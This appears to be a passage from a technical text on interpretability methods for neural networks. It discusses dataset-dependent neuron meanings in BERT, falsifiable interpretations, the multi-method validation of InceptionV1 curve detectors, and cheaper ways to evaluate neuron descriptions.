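Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that even a pattern running through all of a unit's top examples can depend on the dataset. BERT is a 2018 language model, so the examples were sentences instead of photographs.

The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date. The top sentences from a collection of novels described people taking objects out of pockets and cases. Each group of top sentences suggests a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings are unrelated.

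The team then had two annotators look for a pattern in each of many sets of ten sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from but not whether they were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences for neurons, but in only 4 of 29 random sets, so they weren't just imagining the patterns. But across the four datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns.

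Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar topics produce similar activations across the whole layer, and each dataset covers only part of the range of possible sentences. Suppose a neuron responds to some property that has no simple name. In a collection of recipes, the sentences with the most of that property happen to be about soup, and in a collection of sports reports, about rowing. The top ten sentences in each collection have similar activations across the layer, so they share a topic, but the neuron detects neither soup nor rowing.

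The annotators also found patterns for 27 of 33 random directions, about the same rate as for neurons. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a special role in the network. Annotators differed greatly in how many patterns they found, with one finding 23 in 40 directions and another finding 40 in 25 directions.

Some of the changes in meaning may come from comparing strong responses with moderate ones. When the team compared the same neuron's top ten activations in two datasets, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, all ten activations from one dataset were weaker than all ten from the other. A reader who compares datasets should therefore check the activation values as well as the examples.

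Bolukbasi and colleagues found some meanings that held across datasets. They divided each dataset into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words and word fragments appeared in each fifth. For about 1.6% of the pairs of neurons and words, the word became steadily more common as activation rose in all four datasets, or steadily less common in all four. Chance would almost never produce this. They found these patterns by looking at the whole activation range, and argue that looking only at the top examples would be a poor way to find them.

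Newer tools still have this problem. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sparse autoencoder feature that researchers had linked to a chat model's refusals. They had identified the feature from text formatted as chat, and it failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested looking for the same illusion with images, but their evidence comes only from text. Feature visualization could in principle help, because the basic method doesn't choose from a fixed collection of photographs. But the synthetic image could also be misleading, so when it and the top photographs support different interpretations, as they do for 3b:379, the reader needs another test.

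### Interpretations that could fail a test

Leavitt and Morcos think that interpretability research has relied too much on intuition and too little on falsifiable claims. A vivid picture can give people a strong feeling of understanding even when it is inaccurate. They compare inspecting visualizations to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they already believe. Researchers can also pick examples that fit their interpretation, even without meaning to.

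Researchers can use intuition or a visualization to form a hypothesis, then test it by another method. But it has to be clear what result would count against the hypothesis. For example, "3b:379 responds to curves at this angle, whatever their colour, and to little else" makes predictions about images that nobody has looked at yet, while "the visualization of 3b:379 contains curves" is true but describes only the picture.

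The test images also have to distinguish between the competing interpretations. Lee and colleagues give the example of a translation model whose training data mention only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that is active for every doctor might detect doctors or men, and no sentence from those data can show which. This matters because only the first interpretation would mean that the model chooses a masculine word based on someone's profession. To find out, a researcher needs sentences about women who are doctors or men who aren't.

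Lee and colleagues conclude that many interpretations still do not meet this standard. They mainly discuss language models, where researchers often test a feature by strengthening or weakening it. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, has different effects on similar inputs, or has the same effect as changing another.

### Testing a curve detector

The most thorough check of a single channel is probably that of 3b:379 in *Curve Detectors*. Cammarata and colleagues used several kinds of evidence, most of which could have shown that the obvious interpretation was wrong.

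The first test was feature visualization. The images always showed curves, even with a diversity term that rewarded differences between them. If some of the images had shown wheels or fur without a curve, they would have disproved the idea that the channel detects only curves. But this test could not rule out a second kind of image that activates the channel more weakly.

Next, they sampled photographs from across the activation range. The strongest activations came from clear curves, weaker ones from imperfect curves, and those near the threshold mostly from straight lines or images without arcs. The most negative activations came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle. One would expect this gradual change from a curve detector. A different kind of object in the middle of the range would have been evidence against that interpretation.

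To make this less subjective, Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, curves at an opposing angle and unrelated images. The labels matched the activations fairly well, and strong activations came almost entirely from curves.

The labels fitted the weak activations less well, because many images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated still activated the channel. The team used an attribution method to examine what had driven those responses. The method is exact when tracing back one layer, because the channel's activation before the cut-off at zero is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. The resulting pictures showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed, and the team suggested that the channel was better than a person at finding them.

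That may be true, but it makes this part of the test much weaker. If the researchers can always attribute activation on an image without a visible curve to a curve that people can't see, the labels can no longer show that the interpretation is wrong. A fairer test would be to mix such images with others that don't activate the channel, then have new people look for faint curves without knowing which images are which.

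The researchers also estimated how much of the channel's overall output comes from curves. Strong activations are so rare that they hardly show up in a simple count, so the researchers weighted each activation by its size, which makes ten images with an activation of 100 count as much as a thousand images with an activation of 1. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the channel's output. The researchers think the rest comes from labelling errors and misfires on noisy images, but this is a guess, so a reader can't rely on it for a full account of what activates the channel.

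### Drawings, weights and a replacement

Photographs of curves also contain clocks, plates and many other things, so Cammarata and colleagues drew their own curves. They varied the angle and radius systematically and recorded the channel's response to each drawing. Some simple drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the dataset average, and the drawings that produced the strongest activations resembled the visualization.

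The drawings were the best test of the clock interpretation because they contained curves but no clocks. If they had not activated the channel, the team would have had to look for something else that the photographs had in common. The team also used the drawings to test whether the channel responds to any shape at the right orientation. Two straight lines that met at a corner activated it less than a smooth arc did, and the response grew as the researchers rounded off the corner.

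In the drawings, some barely visible changes in angle or radius altered the activation by several standard deviations. Someone who knows that 3b:379 detects curves can therefore predict its typical response to a kind of curve, but may be badly wrong about its response to a particular curve.

In another experiment, the team rotated photographs that activated one curve detector. Its activation gradually fell, while the activation of a detector for the next angle rose. A channel that responded to the colour or texture of the photographs wouldn't have behaved this way.

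The weights are a different kind of evidence, because they show how the channel produces its response. Olah and colleagues found that 3b's curve detectors get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. The strongest positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so each detector adds up evidence for short pieces of curve in the right places. Detectors for curves at the opposite angle have negative weights. The researchers found no set of large weights from fur detectors, which would have suggested a second function, but they did find many small weights whose purpose they didn't know.

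They also looked at which later units use the curve detectors, and found that these include detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved shapes. This fits the interpretation, but a later unit could use a channel to detect curves even if the channel also responded to something else.

Finally, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, used what they had learned from the weights to build curve detectors by hand. The hand-built detectors gave approximately the same responses as the originals to drawn curves of many angles and sizes. If they had misunderstood the main mechanism, the copies would probably have behaved differently. But a comparison on drawn curves can't reveal a response to something that isn't a curve. To find one, someone would have to run both versions on a large set of photographs and look at the ones where they disagree most.

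Olah and colleagues accept that all this evidence doesn't rule out a rare second function. But it makes the main interpretation very hard to doubt, because the tests have different weaknesses. A biased set of photographs can't explain why the channel responds to the drawings, and the arrangement of the weights can't be explained by a drawing being unnatural.

### Are a visualization and some photographs enough?

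Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. Few readers can do that for every channel, but the team thinks a quick look is usually enough to identify a channel's main function, and says its first impression of the curve detectors was basically right. Olah and colleagues also call a visualization combined with dataset examples "quite a strong argument", since the visualization shows something that causes the unit to activate and the examples show what activates it in practice.

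Feature visualizations and dataset examples are better together than either is alone. But when people see only the strongest dataset examples, both come from the top of the activation range and can miss the same things. The first impression of one family of simple detectors turned out to be right, but that doesn't show how often first impressions are right. To find out, researchers would have to write down their interpretations of many randomly chosen channels and then test them all.

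Testing a channel with controlled drawings is a more careful method, but it can mislead too. In tests with drawn curves, another InceptionV1 channel, 4a:406, seems to detect upward-facing curves, with a puzzling response at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the team thinks it is better to call it a detector of tilted circles.

### Cheaper checks

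Many researchers check a written description of a unit by showing people the images that activate it most and asking whether the description fits. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that a proper test would also check whether other images that match the description activate the unit.

Suppose a dataset has ten photographs, of which two show dogs, three show other animals and five show no animals. A unit's activation is 10 for the dog photographs and 0 for the rest. "Dog" and "animal" both fit all the top images, so the usual test can't distinguish between them.

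Oikarinen and colleagues use the correlation between activation and description over the whole dataset instead:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the unit's activation for photograph $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the photograph matches the description and 0 if it doesn't. The $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the averages and standard deviations of $a$ and $c$. In the example, the correlation is 1 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

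Asking three people about every photograph in a large dataset would cost about $600 for one description of one unit. A small random sample is much cheaper, but it will probably contain no lizards if only one photograph in a thousand shows one. The team therefore favors photographs that are likely to be informative, mostly those that activate the unit strongly and that SigLIP scores as matching the description. It then corrects for this choice by giving less weight to answers about photographs that were more likely to be selected. A photograph with 50 times the usual chance of selection counts one fiftieth as much.

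People also make mistakes, which the team measured in about 13% of answers. This is a serious problem when the thing they are looking for is rare. In a thousand photographs with one lizard, a person with that error rate would report about 130 lizards that aren't there. The team therefore combines the answers with an estimate of how common the thing is. Suppose 1% of photographs match a description. If two out of three people say a photograph matches, the probability that it does is only about 6%, although a majority vote would count it as a match. If all three say so, the probability is about 75%.

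With both improvements, the cost falls to about $4 per description. The estimated savings are based partly on a small trial with five units, which the team chose because they had clear meanings such as "lizard". Units with less clear meanings may need more answers.

The team also compared several ways of generating descriptions of units in two vision models. The method that did best overall describes a unit as a weighted mixture of concepts, such as three parts dog and two parts cat. This result makes sense if many units are polysemantic.

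A high correlation still doesn't show what causes the response, because things that nearly always appear together, such as a dog's eye and its face, will correlate with it similarly. Separating their effects requires testing the channel on altered or drawn images, as was done for the curve detectors. Oikarinen and colleagues mention MAIA, a system that automates some of this work. Its language model looks at a unit's top images and can also create or edit images before it writes a description.

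The automatic score from *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* predicts people's forced-choice results quite well and takes even less work, since it needs no people or descriptions. According to Colin and colleagues, it also showed that differences between networks come mainly from a minority of units that are very hard to interpret.

A low score is a good reason to distrust any simple interpretation of a channel, so the score is useful for deciding which channels need more care. But a high score can't confirm a particular interpretation, because the program never receives one. It would give 3b:379 the same score whether the reader thought the channel detected curves or clocks.

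### From a picture to a prediction

Geirhos and colleagues advise treating a visualization as a hypothesis. To do this, a reader should write down what the picture suggests the channel responds to, and what would show that this is wrong, before looking at more evidence.

Suppose a channel's visualization is full of fur and dark eyes, and a reader thinks the channel detects dogs' faces. If the reader is right, photographs that activate the channel moderately should show partial or unclear dog faces, not plain fur. Dog faces from another dataset should usually activate the channel, including ones that look nothing like the visualization. Covering the face should lower the activation more than covering an equally large patch of the dog's body. Cats' faces and furry rugs should activate the channel much less than dogs' faces do.

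Each of these predictions can fail, and each failure suggests a different problem with the interpretation. If rugs activate the channel as strongly as dogs do, it may be detecting fur rather than dog faces. If only some breeds of dog activate it, the interpretation is too broad. If dog faces activate it as predicted but many of the images that activate it moderately show cars, the interpretation is correct but incomplete.

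Sometimes no description of a channel passes these checks, but the channel may still have an understandable role. Gorton found that at least some neurons in InceptionV1 that seem uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features. A reader can then apply the same checks to an interpretation of each sparse autoencoder direction that contributes to the channel.
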